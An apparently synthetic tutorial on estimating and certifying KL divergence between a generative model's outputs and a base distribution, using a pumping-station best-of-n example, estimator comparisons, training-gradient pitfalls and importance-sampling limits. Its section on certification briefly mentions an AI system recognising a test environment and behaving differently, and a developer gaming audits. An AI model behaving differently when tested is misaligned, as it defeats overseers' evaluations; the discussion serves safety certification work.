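# Estimating and certifying how far an output distribution has moved from a base distribution

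## What is being measured, and why can it not simply be computed?

A generative process is anything that produces outputs with some randomness, such as a language model, an image generator, or a search program that tries many candidates and returns one. It is often useful to know how far such a process has moved from a reference that people already understand, for example the same language model before anyone tuned it or built a search on top of it. The process has an output distribution Q, and the reference has a base distribution P. For each possible output y, the ratio Q(y)/P(y) is how many times more probable y is under the process than under the reference. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of the same ratio in molecular simulation, climate science and the training of language models.

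Suppose a language model writes maintenance plans for a pumping station. A program samples 64 plans from it, a second model scores each one by how likely engineers are to approve it, and the program returns the plan with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-n, here with n = 64. P is the distribution of single plans from the model, and Q is the distribution of returned plans. Every candidate is sampled from P, but high-scoring plans are more common among the returned plans than among the candidates, so Q differs from P.

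The log density ratio, ln Q(y)/P(y), is positive where the process makes y likelier than the base does and negative where it makes y less likely. Its average over outputs drawn from Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y)/P(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if Q can produce an output that P never produces.

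The order of the letters matters. Suppose the model can write only three plans, and compare the base with two different processes:

| | Base P | Process that favours the bypass | Process that nearly always repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Replace the pump | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Bypass the safety valve | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | | 1.62 | 0.62 |
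| KL(P‖Q), nats | | 0.66 | 1.57 |

The bypass-favouring process makes a dangerous plan fifty times more likely. In KL(Q‖P) that ratio has weight 0.50, because half of the process's outputs are bypasses, and it contributes 1.96 nats (the other two plans lower the total slightly). In KL(P‖Q) the same ratio has weight 0.01 and barely affects the total. For anyone worried about the valve, KL(P‖Q) therefore ranks the two processes in the wrong order, giving the larger number to the process that only stopped replacing pumps. KL(Q‖P) is more useful to a person living with the outputs because it weights each output by how often the process will produce it.

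Several other measures appear alongside KL. The values here are for the bypass-favouring process.

- Total variation is half the sum of |Q(y) − P(y)|, which is the most by which the probability of any event can differ: 0.49.
- Chi-square divergence is the average of (Q(y)/P(y) − 1)² over outputs drawn from P: 24.3.
- Rényi divergence of order α is ln [Σ Q(y)^α P(y)^(1−α)] / (α − 1), a family in which a higher order gives large ratios more weight: 3.23 nats at order 2.
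- Max-divergence is the largest log density ratio over all outputs: ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) is the standard reference on how these measures are related, though it swaps P and Q and leaves the "half" out of total variation. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1, max-divergence is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and the order-2 value is ln(1 + chi-square). Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the values here go from 1.62 at order 1 to 3.23 at order 2 and 3.91 at order infinity. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL. This bound can be loose. Here it is 0.90, while the true value is 0.49.

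### Coarser views and longer sequences

By the data processing inequality, applying the same map to the outputs of P and Q cannot increase their divergence. Suppose an inspector learns only whether a plan bypasses the valve, which happens in 1% of plans from the base and 50% from the bypass-favouring process. The KL divergence the inspector can measure is 1.61 nats, barely below the full 1.62. A second inspector, who learns only whether the plan orders a new pump, compares 49% for the base with 20% for the other process and finds 0.18 nats. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the full divergence, but the second is nearly useless. The inequality also means that an upper bound on the divergence of a whole process, including drafts and intermediate steps that no customer sees, applies to the visible output, because discarding the drafts is itself a map.

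The chain rule applies to outputs produced in steps, such as text, which a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The KL of the whole sequence is the sum of the expected KLs of the steps. This follows from the fact that Chen and colleagues start from, which is that the density ratio of a sequence is a product of one-step ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose a plan has two steps, each either "open" or "close", and the base picks evenly every time. The process opens first with probability 0.8, which gives a KL of 0.19 nats for the first step. After "open" it opens again with probability 0.9, which gives a KL of 0.37 nats, and after "close" it behaves exactly like the base. The total is 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.49 nats. The weight 0.8 is the process's probability of opening first, not the base's. Small differences add up over long sequences. At 0.01 nats per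 token, a plan of 2,000 tokens is 20 nats away from the base.

### Why people want the number

Interest in this problem comes largely from proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which a verifier checks a system against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. Limiting divergence from the base is one way to get such a bound. If people have used the base long enough to know how often it causes harm, and the new process is provably close to the base, then the new process cannot cause harm much more often.

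How much likelier a rare harmful output can become depends heavily on which divergence is limited. Suppose the base writes a harmful plan once in a million outputs. If max-divergence is limited to 1 nat, no output, and so no set of outputs, can become more than e times likelier, and harmful plans stay below 2.8 in a million. For chi-square, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the bound that an event with probability κ under the base can gain at most √(χ² κ(1 − κ)) in probability. A chi-square of 1 therefore allows about one harmful plan in a thousand. A KL of 1 nat allows nearly one in ten. A process can write harmful plans 9.5% of the time, otherwise behave like the base, and stay within the KL limit, because the log ratio of about 11.5 on harmful plans has a weight of only 0.095 in the average.

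A KL limit alone gives only a weak guarantee about rare disasters. The guarantee becomes strong if the log density ratio seldom strays far from its mean. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a bound of this kind, where the base is a model that never saw a given copyrighted work. If the KL is at most k bits, and the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its mean except with probability δ, then any event has probability at most 2^((1+ε)k) times its probability under the base, plus δ. The bound is never below δ, so to certify that a harm has at most a one-in-a-million chance, one must also show that δ is no more than one in a million.

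Max-divergence avoids the difficulty. This is one reason that differential privacy, the usual mathematical definition of privacy in data analysis, is defined as a limit on max-divergence, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains. But the guarantee is still only as good as the base distribution. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the max-divergence version of the copyright condition and still let users obtain verbatim copies.

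In the pumping station example, selection can turn a small risk in the base into a large one. Wachi and colleagues study best-of-n with an imperfect safety filter applied before scoring. If 1% of the base's plans are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe plan, the chance that the winner is unsafe is at least 47% with 64 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500, because one such plan among the candidates is enough to beat all the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues also show that limiting the chi-square divergence from the filtered base caps this growth however many candidates the program draws, but the limit does not remove the unsafe plans that the filter let through.

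When reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes a model towards bad behaviour, developers already commonly penalize its KL divergence from a trusted model, a practice that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) summarize in the title *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Dalrymple's essay *A list of core AI safety problems* goes further and suggests penalizing plans by how far they make the whole world diverge from a status quo in which no powerful AI acts. A commenter asked how Dalrymple meant to define "divergence" there. The question is fair because a distribution over world histories is much harder to obtain than a distribution over texts.

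### What stands in the way

KL is defined as a sum over every possible output, which is infeasible to compute for text. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the sum with an average of the log density ratio over random samples from Q. The ratio is the larger problem, because for many modern systems nobody can compute it for even one output.

Hidden reasoning is the most familiar obstacle to computing an output's probability. Many language models write a long private text before they answer, and the probability of an answer is a sum over all the private texts that could lead to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, there are 10^5000 possible texts. Tokenization causes a milder version of the same problem. A model might produce "unsafe" as one token, as "un" and "safe", or letter by letter, and the probability of the word is the sum over every split its vocabulary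 allows. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise in many small random steps, so the probability of an image is an integral over every path from noise to that image.

Search is another reason the shift cannot simply be computed. If no two plans tie, best-of-64 returns plan y with probability F(y)^64 − (F(y) − P(y))^64, where P(y) is the probability that the base writes y and F(y) is the probability that it writes a plan scoring no higher than y. But F(y) depends on the scores of all the plans the model could write. A simpler expression, ln n − (n−1)/n, gives the exact KL of best-of-n for continuous outputs and is about 3.17 nats at n = 64. For discrete outputs such as text, it is only an upper limit, and the true value can be much lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this expression to match best-of-n against KL-limited training. For an agent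 that acts in the world, the probability of an outcome also depends on how the world responds, and usually no one knows those probabilities. Finally, a company may know all the probabilities but not disclose them.

These obstacles leave different examiners with different things to work from:

| Access | What the examiner can obtain | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Both densities | Q(y) and P(y) for any output y | Two open-weight models that answer directly, with the token sequence as the output |
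| Conditional probabilities only | The probability of each step given the earlier steps, hidden ones included | A developer's own reasoning model or diffusion model |
| Samples only | Outputs from Q, perhaps also from P | A search program that runs as a sealed unit |
| Restricted API | Answers to a limited number of queries, with whatever probabilities the provider chooses to return | A commercial model that customers reach over the internet |

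P and Q need not be in the same row. The pumping station's operator can compute P exactly for any winning sequence of tokens by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities, but has only samples from Q and a rough idea of F.

Comparing the probabilities that different models give an output can expose problems that inspecting the output cannot. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of an image that secretly encodes a credit card number. Inspecting the image provably cannot reveal the message, but the model that produced it gives that exact image a much higher probability than other models do. The paper's algorithm draws candidates from several models and tends to accept those to which the models give similar probabilities. The resulting risk is at most a chosen factor R times the average risk of the safest models in the group, and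 no one needs to know which models those are. This approach requires being able to sample from each model and compute the probability it gives any candidate.

### Estimating for oneself, certifying to others

The difficulty depends both on access and on who needs to believe the answer. An engineer who wants to know whether a new scoring model has pushed the plans too far from the base is estimating. The errors are accidental, such as an unlucky sample, a bug, or a rare plan that never came up. More samples and more care reduce them, and "about 3 nats" may be all the engineer needs.

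A regulator who has to approve the service needs a certificate, which is an upper limit that holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. A good estimate does not necessarily provide one. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government research programme, makes a similar distinction between ordinary evaluations and guarantees. An evaluation takes a Monte Carlo sample of a model's answers to a finite set of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. Any problem it finds is informative, but finding none gives little assurance about prompts outside the set. Dalrymple would prefer a probability bound that covers an infinite family of starting conditions and comes with a proof that a formally verified program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system might recognize the test environment and behave differently in it, in which case a larger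 test of the same kind would not help.

The company's interest in the result makes the problem harder still. Suppose it has promised to stay within 2 nats of the base. It could leave awkward plans out of the sample, compute the ratios against a different base, or run best-of-4 while the regulator is watching and best-of-64 for its customers. Formulas for sampling error don't cover any of this, because they assume that the samples came from Q. The party with the best access usually has a stake in the number, while the regulator has only the access described in the bottom rows of the table. To rely on the company's samples, the regulator needs some control over how they are generated, for instance by supplying the random numbers that the program must use.

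## How is KL divergence estimated from token probabilities?

KL divergence is easiest to estimate when an engineer can run both models and neither hides any reasoning. For each text sampled from Q, the engineer adds up the log probabilities of its tokens under each model and subtracts P's total from Q's to get the log density ratio. The average of these log ratios over many samples is a Monte Carlo estimate of KL(Q‖P). The estimate converges to the true KL as the number of samples grows, but the log ratios of single samples vary widely, and some are negative even though the true KL never is.

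Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog note whose formulas many training libraries now use, compared three ways to turn one sample y from Q into an estimate. With r = P(y)/Q(y), they are:

- k1 = −ln r, which is the log density ratio itself
- k2 = (ln r)²/2
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Suppose there are only two plans. The base picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the process with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL is 0.0444 nats.

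| | Plan A sampled (r = 1.125) | Plan B sampled (r = 0.5) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.0444 | 0.324 |
| k2 | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.0536 | 0.093 |
| k3 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.0444 | 0.074 |

k1 and k3 are both unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the true KL. But to get the typical error down to a tenth of the true value, the engineer needs about 5,300 samples with k1 and only 280 with k3.

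Adding r − 1 to k1 cancels much of the noise because r − 1 tends to be high when k1 is low. It doesn't change the average, because r averages exactly 1 over samples from Q, provided that Q can produce everything P can. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling breaks this condition. Statisticians call a term like r − 1 a control variate. Any multiple of it would keep the estimate unbiased, but Schulman used a multiple of 1 because ln r never exceeds r − 1, so k3 is never negative.

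k2 is biased, but its average is very close to the KL when P and Q are close. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions of the same width, the bias was 0.2% at a true KL of 0.005 and 25% at 0.5. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL in the closer pair, against 1.42 times for k3. In the more distant pair the gap had nearly closed, at 2 times and 1.7 times.

### When k3 fails

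As the distributions move further apart, k3 becomes much worse than k1, because r is huge for outputs that are rare under Q but common under P. The process from the previous section that nearly always repairs the pump orders a replacement 1% of the time, while the base does so 49% of the time. For a replacement, r is 49 and k3 is 44.1. The standard deviation of k3 is 4.37, against 0.46 for k1. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no replacement orders. In that case the k3 average is about 0.18 nats, when the true KL is 0.62, and the samples vary so little that a confidence limit based on their spread would be badly wrong. The k1 average for the same batch is about 0.67.

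A covariance formula in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) implies that k3 has a lower variance than k1 only if the variance of r under Q is less than twice the sum of KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q). For normal distributions of equal width, this condition holds up to a KL of about 0.63 nats. At 5 nats, the standard deviation is 3.2 for k1 and 148 for k3. With infinitely many possible outputs, the variance of k3 can be infinite even though the KL is finite.

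Long texts make this worse, because r for a whole text is the product of its token ratios. If each token's ratio has a variance of only 0.01, regardless of the preceding tokens, the ratio for a 1,000-token text has a variance of about 21,000. Training libraries usually avoid the product by computing k3 for each token and summing the results, but one token with a very large r can still dominate the sum.

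### Summing exactly over the next token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in a different way. By the chain rule, k1 for a text is a sum of one log ratio per token. Sampling decides both which log ratio enters the sum at each step and which prefix the later steps continue from. The prefixes do have to be sampled, because there are far too many to enumerate. But at any given prefix, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the engineer can replace the sampled log ratio with its exact average:

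Σₜ Σᵥ Q(v | y₍<t₎) ln [Q(v | y₍<t₎) / P(v | y₍<t₎)]

Here t runs over the positions of one sampled text, y₍<t₎ is the text before position t, and v runs over the vocabulary. Replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the sample is called Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate stays unbiased because averaging over the next token and then over prefixes gives the same result as averaging over both at once. It is never negative because each inner sum is a KL divergence.

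In the two-step valve example from the previous section, where the true KL is 0.49 nats, k1 ranges from −1.14 to 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.56 if the plan opens the valve first and 0.19 if the plan closes it first, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

At a single step, the exact average of the log ratio never has a higher variance than the sampled log ratio. Amini and colleagues state the same result as a theorem for whole texts, but it can fail there. Suppose a plan has two steps, each either open or close. The base picks evenly among the four possible plans, and the process picks evenly among three, leaving out the one that opens and then closes. Every plan the process picks is 4/3 times as likely as it is under the base, so k1, the sampled log ratio for the whole plan, is always ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate, which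 adds up the exact averages at each step, is 0.750 if the plan opens first and 0.057 otherwise. It also averages 0.288, but its variance is higher than k1's, which is zero.

Such cases are contrived, and in the experiments the method helped. Amini and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, tuned it to write positive ones, and measured how far it had moved. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per prompt, the results were:

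| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the number of samples needed for a given precision. Tuning the multiple of r − 1 on 1,000 pilot samples brought k3's average back to 6.76, but with no visible gain over k1. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. Rare outputs missing from the samples would also lower the average, as in the pump example. k3 was noisiest on neutral and negative prompts, where the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model gave a much higher probability.

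The exact sums add little computing time, because a model has to calculate its whole next-token distribution anyway to sample from it. But they require the full distribution from both models at every position. Storing these distributions takes a lot of memory, and a commercial API may not provide them.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Developers often want to limit the KL during training as well as measure it. This requires its gradient, which describes how the KL changes with each of the model's parameters. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that estimating the KL from samples and letting the software differentiate the estimate generally gives the wrong gradient.

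The reason is that changing the model changes both the log ratio of each output and how often the model produces that output. Once the samples are fixed, differentiation captures only the change in the estimate itself. For an unbiased estimate k, the full gradient is:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ ln Q(y)]

where E is the average over samples from Q. Differentiating the estimate gives the E[∇k] term and leaves out the other. In the two-plan example, raising the probability of plan B from 0.2 increases the true KL at a rate of 0.811 nats per unit of probability. Differentiating k1 gives −1.25 when plan A is the sample and 5 when plan B is, and these average to zero (0.8 × −1.25 + 0.2 × 5). A penalty built this way adds noise and no restraint at all. k3 gives 0.625, which is the slope of KL(P‖Q), the divergence in the opposite direction. k2 gives 0.811, so the estimator with the wrong value has the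 right gradient.

In text, an early token also affects the KL of later steps. In the valve example, opening first leads to a step that adds 0.37 nats, while closing first leads to one that adds nothing. Software that differentiates each token's KL separately leaves this effect out of the gradient. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the text.

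Tang and Munos found that the choice of gradient made little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. That model stayed close to its starting point, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. The choice mattered a great deal when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Differentiating k3 barely reduced KL(Q‖P), the correct token-by-token gradient reduced it steadily, and the full-text gradient reduced it faster.

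In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect a model's abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the penalty either in the loss, which the software differentiates, or in the reward. A penalty in the reward contributes only the E[k ∇ ln Q(y)] term, which for k1 is the whole gradient.

| Penalty | Gradient | Training |
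|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | Opposite direction of KL, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

k3 in the loss is the version in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. At the weakest penalty, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama the larger gain was on mathematics, at 16% against 4%.

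However, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the log-ratio penalty in the reward and saw training collapse in all three Qwen3 models they tried. This is probably because the penalty distorts GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation. The main runs of Shah and colleagues used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after normalization, and give each token the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards. Compared with putting the penalty in the loss, this raised the share of 2025 AIME competition problems solved within 16 attempts from 22% to 45% with their largest model, but lowered it from 51% to 42% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

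*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends ignoring later tokens when training models that reason at length. In its tests on questions that require a search engine, a method with a whole-text penalty averaged 10.6%, against 31.2% for ordinary GRPO, although the two methods also used different reference models. In a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues, training with no KL penalty did best. A developer can use the correct gradient to reduce the KL, but a lower KL does not always mean a more capable model. Measuring the divergence does not require gradients.

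### Exact sums over the likeliest tokens

Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation during training. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, and *KL for a KL* (2026) explains that the software has to differentiate through each one at every position. Much of the recent work concerns on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model (Q) writes texts and learns to match a larger "teacher" (P) on them. Many of these systems sum over only the k most likely tokens, with k typically between 4 and 32.

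Leaving out the remaining tokens can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose each plan in the previous section's first table is a single token, and the process bypasses the safety valve half the time. The true KL is 1.62 nats. Summing over only the base's two most likely tokens, repair and replace, gives −0.33. Rescaling those two probabilities to sum to 1 under each model gives 0.02, which would suggest that almost nothing had changed. Summing over the process's own two most likely tokens includes the bypass but gives 1.80.

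The remedy is to sum exactly over the list and estimate the remaining "tail" by sampling. In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) reuse the token the student has just generated, adding a correction based on its log ratio only if it is not on the list. With the base's list in the pump example, this adds 3.91 nats in half of the samples and brings the average back to 1.62. Zhang and Ba get a lower variance by drawing an extra token from the tail at every position and weighting it by the tail's total probability.

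Corrections applied only when a tail token is sampled are large and sudden. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) calculates that even if the list covers 98.4% of the probability, a text of 30,000 tokens triggers more than 460 such corrections. Its method treats the whole tail as one extra token, whose probability under each model is whatever the list leaves over. By the data processing inequality, the resulting KL never exceeds the true KL at that step. A sampled tail token then needs only a small correction for differences within the tail. With a list of four tokens, the method cut gradient variance by 52–75% compared with using the sampled token alone.

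Leaving out the tail has a less consistent effect on trained models. Meng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a list of 16 tokens. It averaged 45.1% on seven mathematics tests with the tail correction, and 40.7% both without the correction and with the sampled token alone. Zhang and Ba, using 32 tokens and the opposite direction of KL, got 42.3% with the tail and 42.2% without it. Zhang and Ba's uncorrected sum kept the original probabilities, whereas Meng and colleagues rescaled theirs, which hides any movement of probability between the list and the tail. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found the same broad patterns in training with single-token sampling as with full-vocabulary sums. Dropping the tail may be harmless in some training runs, but it is unsafe when measuring divergence, because a token missing from the list can account for nearly all of it.

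## How does the number of samples needed grow with the divergence?

The estimates in the previous section average over outputs from Q, but sometimes only outputs from P are available. Suppose engineers have already inspected thousands of the untuned model's plans, and the pumping station's operator wants to know how often a newly tuned model would bypass the safety valve before anyone runs it. If the operator can compute both models' probabilities for each old plan, the old plans can be used to estimate this rate without generating new ones.

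Importance sampling gives each plan y a weight w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). The average of w(y)f(y) over n plans drawn from P then estimates the average of f(y) under Q. When f(y) is 1 for a bypass and 0 otherwise, this estimates the bypass rate under Q. The estimate is unbiased because P(y)w(y) = Q(y). Averaging w(y) ln w(y) over plans drawn from P gives an unbiased estimate of KL(Q‖P).

An unbiased estimate can still be unreliable. For the bypass-favouring process of the first section, the weights are 0.6 for a repair, 0.41 for a replacement and 50 for a bypass. A batch of 100 base plans has a 37% chance of containing no bypass. The estimated bypass rate is then zero instead of one half, and the estimated KL is about −0.34 nats instead of 1.62. With 10,000 base plans, the typical error in the bypass rate is 5 percentage points, which the operator could match with 100 plans sampled from the bypass-favouring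 process itself.

### The exponential rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL(Q‖P)) samples from P are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, provided that the log density ratio of an output from Q is usually close to its mean, the KL. Nearly every output from Q is then about exp(KL) times more likely under Q than under P. Together, these outputs have probability near 1 under Q and therefore near exp(−KL) under P, so it takes about exp(KL) draws from P to get one of them. Until then, the sample contains almost nothing that Q is likely to produce.

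| KL(Q‖P), nats | Samples from P, exp(KL) | Time at one sample a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 22,000 | 6 hours |
| 20 | 485 million | 15 years |

The rule is easiest to check when Q is P restricted to some event, such as plans that pass a strict filter. If one base plan in 1,000 passes, every passing plan is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P, and the KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond exponential tilting* that exp(KL) is then exactly the expected number of draws until the event first occurs.

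The theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t), the expected absolute error is at most

‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln w(y) > KL + t/2])

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under Q, and the probability is over outputs y from Q. If n = exp(KL − t), consider the average weight, whose true value is 1. The chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + Pr[ln w(y) ≤ KL − t/2] / (1 − δ)

With a thousandth of exp(KL) samples, for example, the probability that the average weight reaches one half is at most 3% plus twice the probability that a log ratio is at least 3.5 nats below its mean. Too few samples therefore tend to give an estimate that is too low. The first half of the result is loose, since reducing its e^(−t/4) term to 0.1 requires 10,000 times exp(KL) samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimize this bound.

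The condition about the mean matters in practice. The bypass-favouring process has a KL of 1.62 nats, so the rule suggests five samples, but five base plans have a 95% chance of containing no bypass. The log ratio is 3.91 for half of the process's plans and negative for the rest, so it is never near its mean of 1.62. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the condition with an exact one. Over a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges if and only if the ratio Q(y)/P(y), for y drawn from Q, becomes negligible compared with n. Half of this process's plans have a ratio of 50, so n has to be much larger than 50.

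Estimating rare harms takes even more samples. The process described in the first section stays within 1 nat of the base while raising the rate of harmful plans from one in a million to 9.5%. Here exp(KL) is less than 3, yet the operator would need about a million base plans to see one harmful plan. A separate theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis covers this case. For estimating an event's probability to within a small fraction of its value, the relevant divergence is that of Q restricted to the event, measured from P. If the process picks among harmful plans in the same proportions as the base, this divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and the theorem correctly gives a sample size of about a million. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same sample size by a different method.

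When an output is built from many similar steps, the log ratio is a sum of many terms, and its standard deviation grows more slowly than its mean. For example, a plan might consist of 100 independent yes-or-no choices, where the base chooses yes 50% of the time and the process chooses yes 70% of the time. The KL is then 8.2 nats, and exp(KL) is about 3,700. But the log ratio still has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the theorem determines the sample size only to within a factor of about 50 either way.

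### Chi-square and infinite variance

The older way to choose a sample size is to compute the variance of the estimate. The variance of the average weight is χ²/n, where χ² is the chi-square divergence, so keeping it small requires many more than χ² samples. In the example with 100 choices, χ² is 2.8 million. For two normal distributions of equal width, 1 + χ² is the square of exp(KL), so when exp(KL) is 22,000, as in the table, χ² is about 485 million.

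Chi-square gives such large numbers because rare, enormous weights dominate a variance. An estimate can be close to the truth nearly every time and still have a huge variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) therefore treats a small variance as sufficient but not necessary for success, and derives minimum sample sizes from several divergences. A set of n weighted samples can differ from the same set with equal weights by at most ln n nats of KL, or n − 1 in chi-square, and reaches these limits when one sample carries all the weight. The weighted samples cannot reproduce a true divergence well above the corresponding limit. With KL, this gives a minimum of roughly exp(KL) samples, regardless of how the log ratios are spread.

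Chi-square is hard to estimate from samples, as one of Sanz-Alonso's figures shows. For normal distributions 3.5 standard deviations apart, the KL criterion requires at least 217 samples. Sanz-Alonso estimated chi-square from 100 million samples and got a requirement of about 10,000. With the exact value, χ² = exp(3.5²) − 1, the requirement is about 173,000. The estimate was too low, probably because almost none of the 100 million samples landed where the squared ratio is largest.

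Chi-square can also be infinite when the KL is small. Let P be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and Q one with the same centre and standard deviation 2. The KL is 0.81 nats, but χ² is infinite, as it is whenever Q's variance is at least twice P's. The estimate still converges slowly as the sample grows, even though no sample is large enough by the variance criterion. About one base sample in 1,000 lies more than 3.3 from the centre, where 10% of Q's outputs fall, and about one in a million lies beyond 4.9, where 1.4% of them fall. A larger sample covers more of Q, but a good estimate needs far more than exp(0.81), or about two, samples.

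### Why the effective sample size can look healthy

Nobody knows the KL in advance, so practitioners usually judge a sample by its effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is meant to be the number of direct samples from Q that would be as informative as the n weighted samples. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates. For large n it approaches n/(1 + χ²). With 100 plans and the bypass-favouring process, this is about 4.

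Suppose a batch of 100 base plans contains no bypass. Every weight is 0.6 or 0.41, and the ESS is 97. If one repair in the batch had been a bypass instead, the ESS would have been about 4. The ESS is therefore near its maximum even though the sample has missed half of what the process does, and it would drop sharply on the first draw that contained any useful information.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that the derivation of the ESS formula relies on several approximations that rarely hold. The formula uses only the observed weights, so the ESS never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. It also ignores what the user wants to estimate. If P and Q are identical, the ESS is n, even if n is 1,000 and the user wants to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million harm.

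The effective sample size (ESS) can be close to its maximum even when the samples miss large parts of the target, including with trained models. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) tested a target distribution with eight clusters. When the samples came from a distribution that matched one cluster exactly, the ESS was 98% to 99.6% of its maximum, although the samples missed 87% of the target. For neural samplers that had learned only two of the eight clusters, the ESS was 91% to 97% of its maximum.

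When both probabilities are properly normalized, the average weight can reveal some omissions, because it should be 1. In the batch without a bypass, it is 0.51. The ESS doesn't reflect this shortfall, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ESS unchanged. Smaller omissions are harder to spot from the average. In the example with 9.5% harmful plans, a sample with no harmful plan has an average weight of 0.905, and with weights as varied as those of real texts, sampling noise could hide the shortfall.

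Other diagnostics computed from the same sample can mislead in similar ways. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a test based on the estimated variance will very probably indicate success by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however far apart P and Q are. They suggested watching the largest single weight's share of the total weight instead, but gave a counterexample to this too. Suppose P is uniform over a very large number of outputs, and Q is P with half of the probability moved onto one of them. Every weight is 1/2 until that output is sampled, so the largest share can be small even though the sample has missed half of Q's probability.

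Estimating the KL from the normalized weights does not help either. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies the natural estimate, the KL between the normalized weights and equal weights. With n samples, this estimate cannot exceed ln n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Its average over repeated samples is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) above the true KL, but can be far below it. For the batch without a bypass, the estimate is 0.02 nats.

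### A limit on every method

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that no estimator can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suppose someone knows Q completely but knows P only through N samples, and wants a lower bound on KL(Q‖P), for instance to prove that a process has moved far from its base. If the method is distribution-free, meaning that its bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever P and Q are, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the bound it reports is no higher than ln N.

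The proof compares P with a slightly altered base, P′, which draws from P with probability 1 − 1/N and from Q with probability 1/N.

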